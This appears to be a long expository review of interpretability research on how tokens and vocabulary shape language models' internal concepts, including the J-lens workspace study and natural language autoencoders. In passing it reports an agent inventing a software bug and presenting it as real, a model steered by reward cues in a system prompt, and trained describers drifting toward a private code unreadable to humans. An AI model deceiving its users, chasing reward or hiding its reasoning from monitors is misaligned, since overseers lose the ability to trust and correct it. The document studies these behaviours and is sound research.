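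In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) looked for effects of tokenization on meaning. Chinese characters contain components called semantic radicals, which often hint at the character's meaning. "Tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, both contain the "grass" radical. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and these were assigned in order of radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. A tokenizer may turn those two bytes into a token. GPT-4 represents "tea" as token 91994 followed by 114, and "stem" as token 91994 followed by 236.

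Two random characters share a radical about 2% of the time, but two that begin with the same token do so about 70% of the time in GPT-4 and 94% in GPT-4o. Because the match is imperfect, Haslett could separate the effect of the token from that of the radical. For instance, the characters for "camel" and "tailbone" begin with the same GPT-4o token but have different radicals, "horse" and "bone".

Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether pairs of characters had the same radical. A shared first token made "yes" more likely by about 22, 54 and 43 percentage points, after controlling for the actual radicals and for similarity of meaning. GPT-4o and Llama were more likely to say "yes" to pairs that shared only a token than to pairs that shared only a radical. In response to a prompt that didn't mention radicals, the models also rated characters with a shared first token as closer in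 meaning, by 0.59, 0.26 and 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

GPT-4 did worse on pairs of characters with the same radical when each character was a single token. It gave the correct answer a probability of 22%, compared with 99% when each character consisted of three one-byte tokens. This happened even though the single-token characters were more common, so GPT-4 had presumably seen them more often. Separate bytes reveal some of a character's internal structure, which a single token hides.

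Haslett found a smaller effect in 12 European languages. In one test, GPT-4 had to pick which of "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering" was unlike the others. All five end in "-ing", but GPT-4's tokenizer splits "whimpering" so that its final token is "pering". Across all the languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the odd final token 34% of the time and Llama 26%, compared with about 20% when all five final tokens matched. The effect was significant in English for all three models, but not in every language.

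The Chinese results are consistent with the renumbering argument, and they show how a human classification can enter a model through its tokens. Shuffling the 256 byte values would change nothing, because the characters for "tea" and "stem" would still share their first two bytes. Giving each character a random string of bytes would remove that overlap, and the model would lose a clue to how people classified the characters.

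But the way a tokenizer splits words can also make a model's categories slightly different from human ones. English speakers don't group words by whether they end in "pering". To the extent that these splits affect meaning, they are an unreliable anchor to human language. It is unclear how much they affect the model's concepts, because Haslett measured answers and not activations. A model asked for the odd one out might reasonably go by spelling, even if its concept of whimpering is ordinary. The similarity ratings are harder to explain this way.

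### Building words from arbitrary pieces

Models seem to repair many bad splits. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which indicates much about the word's meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to such pieces inside Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a vector, to identify the current token and its neighbours at each layer.

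For most tokens, the probes kept working reasonably well through the early layers, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or name. For example, once the model has processed "Wars" in "Star Wars", the vector at that position no longer clearly shows that the tokens were "Star" and "Wars". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has overwritten the individual tokens with a representation of the whole, as if it had an implicit vocabulary of words and names in addition to its token vocabulary.

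They then tried to list that vocabulary. Their score for a stretch of text is high when the probes become worse at identifying the tokens inside it between layers 1 and 9, and low when they become worse at identifying tokens outside it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. For Llama-3-8b it found about 900, of which about 5% were words or names. Some of the others were phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Llama-3-8b's token vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words may need to be assembled from several tokens.

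The method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, even in Llama-2-7b. It is therefore more useful as evidence that a model combines some tokens into larger units than as a guide to what those units are. A drop in a probe's accuracy might also mean that the model has moved the information into a form a linear probe can't detect.

These results are compatible with Haslett's. A model may learn to assemble familiar words from their pieces early on, while the pieces still influence how it handles rarer words. Haslett's data give this some support, since GPT-4o and Llama showed the largest effects on the radical question and were tested on rarer characters than GPT-4 was. Feucht and colleagues studied only known names and words. If this is right, the middle layers of a large model depend less on its official vocabulary than the input does, and a person would recognise many of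 the units those layers work with.

### Bytes, sentences and continuous vectors

Some newer designs depart further from ordinary tokens. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer reads raw bytes and groups them into patches, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. Meta's Large Concept Model predicts a vector for the next sentence, using a space of sentence vectors that another model learned from human text. CALM (Continuous Autoregressive Language Models) compresses several tokens into one continuous vector and predicts the next such vector.

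All three still learn from human writing, so they could help separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the text. The most informative experiment would train one of them and an ordinary token model on the same text, apply dictionary learning to both and compare the features. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. These models can produce good text, so standard tokens aren't necessary for using language, but this is only weak evidence about whether their internal concepts match those of token models.

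### A network that invented its own words

A vocabulary could also make a model easier to understand simply because it is discrete, meaning the model has to choose from a fixed list. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, studied this without any human language. They generated small square boards of coloured tiles, each with a uniform background and one or more objects made of several tiles. They then hid some of the tiles and trained a small transformer to fill them in.

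The network learned to represent objects without being told which ones existed. When the researchers edited a vector to replace one object's representation with another's, the network filled in the hidden tile as if it belonged to the second object.

Ferry and colleagues then added a second network that had to describe the board in a short "sentence". This second network produced a row of vectors, and the program replaced each with the nearest entry in a learned list, the network's vocabulary. The entries had no meaning at the start. The first network started with every tile hidden and had to rebuild the whole board from the sentence alone. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding and the use of fewer words.

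The resulting code was nearly one-to-one. The network generally used the same word in the same place for boards with the same background, and likewise for boards with the same object. The researchers worked out which words went with which features and composed their own sentences for more than 4,000 boards. The network rebuilt most of the boards correctly from these sentences, even though on average about 15% of the words differed from those it would have chosen. The researchers could also take the word changes that switched one background to another and apply them to a sentence about a different object, usually with the right result.

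This suggests that a discrete code can be readable without any connection to human language. But the code was readable partly because the researchers had built the boards from a short list of backgrounds, objects and positions, and knew what to look for. The training also favoured short sentences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness. A fair comparison would put continuous vectors through the same bottleneck, with a similar pressure to be brief. The original network had already learned to represent the objects without a bottleneck, so the invented words mostly made existing concepts easier to find.

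## How much of a language model's internal activity can be put into words

A model's concepts don't seem to depend much on which symbols its input uses, but they might still take the form of words while it runs. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have tried to measure to what extent they do. One of their methods turns an internal vector into a short list of tokens, and another turns it into a few paragraphs of English.

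### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest way to read an internal vector is the logit lens. It takes a vector from an earlier layer, skips the remaining layers, applies the unembedding, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Researchers call this general approach vocabulary projection. The logit lens works well near the end of a model but often produces gibberish in earlier layers, because it relies on every layer storing information in the same way.

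Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "river" and the second as the score for "bank". A middle layer produces the vector (3, 1), which the logit lens reads as "river". But if the later layers swap the two numbers, the final vector is (1, 3) and the model outputs "bank". A better lens would swap the numbers before reading them.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a correction of this kind for real models, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. The Jacobian here is a table of how much each number in the final vector changes in response to a slight change in each number in an earlier vector. In the toy example, this table is the matrix that swaps the two numbers. In a real model, it varies from text to text because the later layers do different things with the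 same vector.

To build the lens for layer ℓ, the researchers computed the Jacobian from the vector at position t to the final vectors at that position and every later position t′. They then averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resembled pretraining text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

To read a particular vector h_ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the unembedding W_U:

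lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Because the average includes later positions, the lens can detect words that the model may produce later. Averaging also removes effects specific to one text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", pushing a middle layer towards "spider" makes "8" more likely, but in most other texts it would make "spider" more likely. The average mostly keeps the effect on "spider", so the lens decodes the vector as "spider".

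The researchers found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this prompt, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, gives other examples. The lens listed "ERROR" while the model read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned, and a protein's function while the model read the raw letters of its sequence.

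The lists that contain words for unspoken intermediate ideas come from layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few, they are just predictions of the next token.

### A small part of the vector

The J-lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has more tokens than a vector has dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions might reproduce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built by adding positive amounts of only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This is like dictionary learning, except that the model's vocabulary fixes the dictionary in advance.

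To see how much of a real vector fits this description, the researchers approximated it by adding word directions until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, this took a median of about 25 directions. Together, these directions never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance (how far the vectors spread around their average) beyond what random directions explained.

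Twenty-five tokens can represent fewer than 25 ideas, because related words appear together. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any comma, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model was probably representing the category, which the lens could show only by listing its members.

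The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory behind the study, that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they also suspect that reading the contents through output tokens inflates the count, because several tokens may describe aspects of the same thing.

### What the word directions do

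A small part of a vector can still have a large effect on a model's output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens listed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, its answer changed to rugby.

Other directions might encode soccer just as well, so the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each concept vector into a J-space part, made from 16 word directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

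A similar test used two-step questions like the one about the spider, where replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. For these concepts, the J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance.

The table shows how often each swap worked. A swap counted as working in the naming test if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and in the two-step test if the new answer was the most likely one. For the last column, the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's word directions at their original values, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into them.

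| Test | Word directions themselves | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, word directions held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The gap in the naming test is partly due to rescaling. The researchers scaled both parts to the same length before swapping them, but in the original concept vectors the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The figures therefore compare how effective each part is for its length. The last column is stronger evidence because it shows that even the remainder's modest effect passed mostly through the word directions.

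In the two-step test, swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work just because the "spider" direction already contains some "8", which might change the answer without any reasoning. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content in general, by deleting the ten strongest word directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still write fluently, judge sentiment and grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Claude Haiku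 4.5, a smaller model.

The boundary between these groups isn't entirely clear. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, but scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also fell below Haiku's.

On a set of mathematics problems, the damage was much smaller when the model used a chain of thought than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. If they are right, the model can keep some intermediate results in either written tokens or word directions.

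### What lies outside the J-space

In one experiment, the model read passages in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence the researchers had inserted. It evidently used another representation of the language for routine writing.

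The same thing can happen with numbers. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line had. In one case, moving the counts in the forties up to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines. Information outside the J-space can therefore correspond to an ordinary human concept, such as the number of characters in a line, and the model can sometimes put that information into words when a task calls for it.

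Only a small fraction of the features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the J-space, and most of the others involve low-level syntax and bookkeeping. But syntax and bookkeeping don't seem to explain the 93% of a concept vector that lies outside the J-space. Every concept vector came from the same request with a different concept filled in, so subtracting the average should largely cancel whatever the requests had in common. The part outside the J-space probably contains something specific to the concept, such as facts about it, the spelling of its name or features that have no name. The swap experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

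### Do the word directions anchor the model's concepts?

The lens can return only items from the vocabulary, so its output doesn't show that Claude thinks in words or that its concepts are tied to human language. For a useful concept that has no name, the lens would list the nearest tokens, or a jumble of them. Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space was built to capture what the model can report, so its role in verbal report is not very surprising. Its role in silent reasoning is a real discovery, because the way the lens is built doesn't guarantee it.

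The comparison with the remainder doesn't answer the question either, because the researchers chose concepts that had names. Each two-step question had a known intermediate concept, such as "spider", so the test could not include intermediates without names. The results are good evidence that when Claude reasons through a concept people have a word for, its answer depends mostly on the word-like part of the representation, but they are little evidence about whether it also reasons through concepts people have no word for.

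Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge much of this. A concept such as "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, appears as two tokens that a reader has to put together. Other concepts may be spread over so many tokens that nobody would recognise them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. These could be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content that people fail to recognise, and the researchers haven't measured how common such lists are. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, since a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't indicate which belongs to which.

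One measurement suggests that the J-space misses some of the concepts the model uses. In the middle layers, the feed-forward networks amplify word directions by up to about ten times as much as random directions. Early in this band, they amplify some sparse-autoencoder features even more strongly than word directions. These features show that the vocabulary isn't a perfect list of the model's working concepts. But the missing concepts may be ordinary ones that take two or three tokens to name, because these features are the ones most closely aligned with the J-space.

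A model that can report a result may also be unable to report how it got it. Dehaene and Naccache cite an earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used. A model might therefore hold nameable sums in its J-space but reach them by a method it can't describe.

The study's best evidence for a pull towards familiar concepts comes from an experiment whose main measurement doesn't use the lens. The researchers ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the vectors for two countries. They varied the proportions and measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. In the early layers, it moved smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other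 and switched abruptly between them. The model seems to pull an input that lies between tokens towards a familiar concept. Both ends of the line were country names, however, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a vector far from any familiar concept.

### Output, text and feedback

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have a special role because a language model can act only by producing tokens, which makes it convenient to store results in a form close to the vocabulary. Words may instead have this role because both the input and the output consist of them. The researchers predict that a model that can generate images could develop a visual part to its workspace.

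On either account, a model's working concepts would partly reflect what it has to read and write. This is more specific than the claim that training on human text makes a model's concepts human. The J-lens would be little help in testing it on a model that writes single bytes. Such a model might still use a concept of spiders in its reasoning, but the lens could only describe that concept using directions for individual bytes.

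Token feedback seems less important here. A base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant, already had a J-space that played a role in its processing. The model is therefore unlikely to have needed long chains of thought of its own to develop these word-like representations.

Training a model to say certain things can also change how it behaves when it isn't saying them. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise a session in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and presented it as real. The average dishonesty score, where 1 is the worst, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. When the researchers removed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. In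 a second test, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement in the second test must therefore have come from changes that the removed directions didn't capture.

### Which language the middle layers use

Claude can use many languages, so even if its intermediate concepts are word-like, they need not be English words. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens listed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long") instead.

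Gurnee and colleagues remark that the model in some sense "thinks in English". They cite Wendler and colleagues, who had also found an intermediate stage aligned with English when a model processed texts in other languages.

But English tokens in the list don't prove that the middle layers contain English. Suppose the model uses one direction for bigness in every language. The lens can only represent that direction as tokens, and the tokens that the direction most often leads to rank highest. The 1,000 prompts behind the lens resemble pretraining text, which is presumably mostly English, so "big" could rank above "大" even if the direction were shared across languages. The swap can't distinguish these possibilities, because changing a shared direction would change the Chinese answer too.

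Two other results in the study fit a shared space better than translation into English. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in an English conversation, the lens listed the Chinese character for "fake" as well as "fake", "fraud" and "poison". If the model simply translated everything into English, it is not obvious why a Chinese character would be active there. In the Spanish experiment, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour". The model seems to have represented the greeting separately from the language used to say it.

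K and colleagues' results with Fake-English also support this view. On balance, the middle layers of a multilingual model seem to use a shared space that is closer to English than to other languages, rather than English itself. But the direct evidence from Claude is a few worked examples, so it is unclear how general the pattern is. A shared space would make the concepts less dependent on the words of any one language, but not independent of human text.

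### Passing a vector through English

Sentences can express relations that a list of tokens leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, must rebuild the vector from the description alone. It uses only the layers up to the one that produced the original vector, followed by a simple learned adjustment.

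As Anthropic explains in a summary of the method, nobody knows what thoughts a vector encodes, so nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate. Training instead rewards descriptions that allow the reconstructor to get close to the original vector. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all the vectors. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and rebuilding every vector perfectly scores 1.

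The two copies first learned from summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which brought the score to about 0.3–0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, and from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma-3-27B.

A few paragraphs of English can therefore recover 60–80% of the variance in a vector, whereas 25 word directions account for at most a tenth. These percentages don't measure how much of the model's thinking fits into English, because variance counts each part of a vector by its size, which is a poor guide to its importance. In Gurnee and colleagues' naming test, a part with 6–7% of the variance accounted for nearly all of the effect. The 20–40% that the English descriptions fail to recover could contain something equally important or be mostly noise.

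The reconstructor may also supply information that the description leaves out. For example, a model might have a nameless feature that becomes active whenever it reads a limerick. The description "a limerick about a rabbit" doesn't mention this feature, but the reconstructor started as a copy of the same model, so reading those words may activate the feature anyway. The description would then work partly by causing the reconstructor to recreate a similar state. The score can therefore be high even if the vector contains many features that nobody has put into words.

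### Checking for codes and inventions

Two models trained together could develop a private code, in which a description's wording carries information that a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but shortening them also removes ordinary information. The French result suggests that the reconstructor relies mainly on what the descriptions mean, since few English words would survive translation.

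This readability depends heavily on the starting point. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction score improved. Passing all the information through tokens from an ordinary vocabulary did not keep the text readable. In later runs, the summaries and a penalty for drifting too far during training kept it readable. The researchers think that enough further training would probably still produce a hidden code.

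This is some of the clearest evidence on what makes tokens readable. The garbled runs fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that habits learned from human text keep written tokens readable. But these runs came from a specially trained describer, not a model's own reasoning, so they don't show how quickly a chain of thought would degrade in the same way.

A readable description can still be false. When the original text was about Korean historical records, for example, one description included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims about the input text and check them. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training.

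Deleting a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. True claims are also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for repeated themes rather than trusting individual details.

All of these checks concern the input text, which anyone can look up. Claims about what a model is planning or believes are harder to verify. To test some of these claims, the researchers edited the description and observed what the model did. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, rebuilt a vector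 from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit may just have made the model more likely to say it. A second test avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit contained no instruction to give an odd number, so the description had probably captured a belief that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour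 was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

In another case, the training data provided the confirmation. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its internal activity referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had identified Russian as the user's real language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

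Even a description that passes such tests may not match the model's computation exactly. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things from a vector that the original model never worked out. It could also miss information that the original model uses but can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. A model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations.

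## Representations in language models that no word names

Claude can track how many characters a line contains while the J-lens shows no numbers, so some of its useful representations don't take the form of words. Researchers have worked out what a few such representations look like, and have mostly found familiar quantities, such as the size of a number, stored in forms that people wouldn't use to write them down.

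### Adding by rotation

The clearest case comes from a network that never saw human language. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. Each number was a single token. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly.

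The network had learned to place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles. On a clock face, for instance, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, two numbers that fix a point on the circle. For 5 they are −0.87 and 0.50, and for 9 they are 0 and −1. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

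cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.50 × −1) = 0.50

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (0.50 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87

The angle with cosine 0.50 and sine 0.87 is 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is the correct time nine hours after 5 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because an angle that passes 360° starts again from 0.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate C as cos(A + B − C). On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore uses five circles at once. On each circle, adding one to a number moves it by k/113 of a full turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 depending on the circle. An answer that is wrong by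 8 scores 0.998 on the circle where k is 14, because eight steps there make almost exactly one turn, but it scores −0.99 where k is 35. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network performed no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

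Few people would think of adding this way, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method, so it is at most an unnamed concept on the scale of alienness. Someone reading the raw weights would still have seen what looked like a tangled representation. The researchers saw the pattern only when they applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values down into waves.

### The number helix

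In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a similar method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three models trained on ordinary text. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

In these models, a line and four circles together approximate the vector for a number a:

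h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to the activations, places these nine values in the model's much larger vector. The line represents the number's approximate size. The circle with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so 27, 37 and 47 share a position on it, and the circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line and one circle make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

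To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum, changed the first number, and then put back the original number's vector. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Putting back a helix approximation of the vector instead raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial approximation with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

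GPT-J seems to add in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in later layers turn it into scores for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, though they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in GPT-J. For some other tasks, such as dividing by 5, the helix worked less well than keeping the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, so the number vectors probably contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

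The periods of the language models' circles suggest that human text influenced them. The small network's frequencies, such as 14 and 35, mean nothing to a person, but three of the language models' periods match how people write and sort numbers: 2 separates odd from even, 10 gives the last digit, and 100 gives the last two digits. GPT-J receives every number up to 361 as a single token, without its separate digits, so it presumably learned the decimal pattern from how people use numbers in text. This is modest evidence that human text can shape even a representation with no obvious verbal form. The evidence is weaker for the period of 100, which the researchers chose partly because people count in tens.

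### A curve for the length of a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only a list of token numbers, so it can't see the margin as a person can. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and calculate whether the next word will fit. In one prompt, the width was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model had to start a new line.

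The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve within those dimensions. Using dictionary learning, the researchers found ten features that divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One responds when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another at about 45 to 65. These features resemble place cells in animal brains, which become active when the animal is in a particular place.

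A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without taking up much space. If the model stored the counts along a straight line, it would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, which noise could blur. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the character count with the width of the text. The model represents that width on a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes these heads respond when the line is nearly full. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word are represented at right angles to each other,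 so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Swapping in a different count's average vector changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The number of characters in a line is a familiar quantity, and only the way the model stores it is unusual. Like the helix, the curve looked strange at first but turned out to have a fairly short explanation. But such successes are a biased sample, since Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues say that studying the geometry directly is straightforward for known quantities and much harder for complex concepts that nobody knows how to measure. An alien abstraction would presumably be among the harder ones.

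### How a tool can make a representation look tangled

Small transformers can also learn to multiply modulo a prime. When researchers applied the Fourier transform that had explained addition, they found nearly all frequencies instead of a handful, so multiplication seemed to use a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the choice of transform.

Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5 and 3⁶ = 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵ = 5, which matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network also adds exponents, which turns multiplication back into addition. A transform suited to multiplication showed only a few frequencies, and the neurons formed clear groups.

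Without that transform, this representation would have counted as tangled, and dictionary learning could mislead researchers in the same way.

Researchers judge a dictionary in four main ways:

- They measure how much of the activations' variance it fails to rebuild.
- They count how many of its features have a description that correctly predicts where the feature responds.
- They check whether dictionaries of other sizes contain the same features.
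- They change a feature and see whether the model's output changes as its description would suggest.

A tangled representation should score badly on all of these measures, but so might an orderly one that doesn't suit the tool. The days of the week may be an example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day four days after Saturday. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither dimension means much alone. A dictionary of single directions might list seven separate days without showing that Sunday is next to Monday.

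*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the view that models represent the days of the week as a ring. The researchers collected about 50,000 web excerpts ending in a day of the week, then replaced that day with each of the seven. This let them test whether a vector between two days had moved around the ring or whether the preceding text had shifted all seven days together. If the days are separate spokes, a list of seven features may describe them well.

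### What dictionaries leave out

The part of a model's activation vector that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is an obvious place to look for concepts that no word names. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found that this error is surprisingly regular. A linear function of the original vector could predict about half of the error and over 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders had high error on mostly the same stretches of text as smaller ones, so increasing their size may not be enough to remove the error.

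Engels and Smith think the part of the autoencoder's error that their formula couldn't predict may be fundamentally different from the rest. It could contain tangled representations or come from the autoencoder's own mistakes. Using the output of an autoencoder from an earlier layer reduced this part of the error more than a better way of choosing features did, which suggests some of the missing information was already available in a form a dictionary of features could describe.

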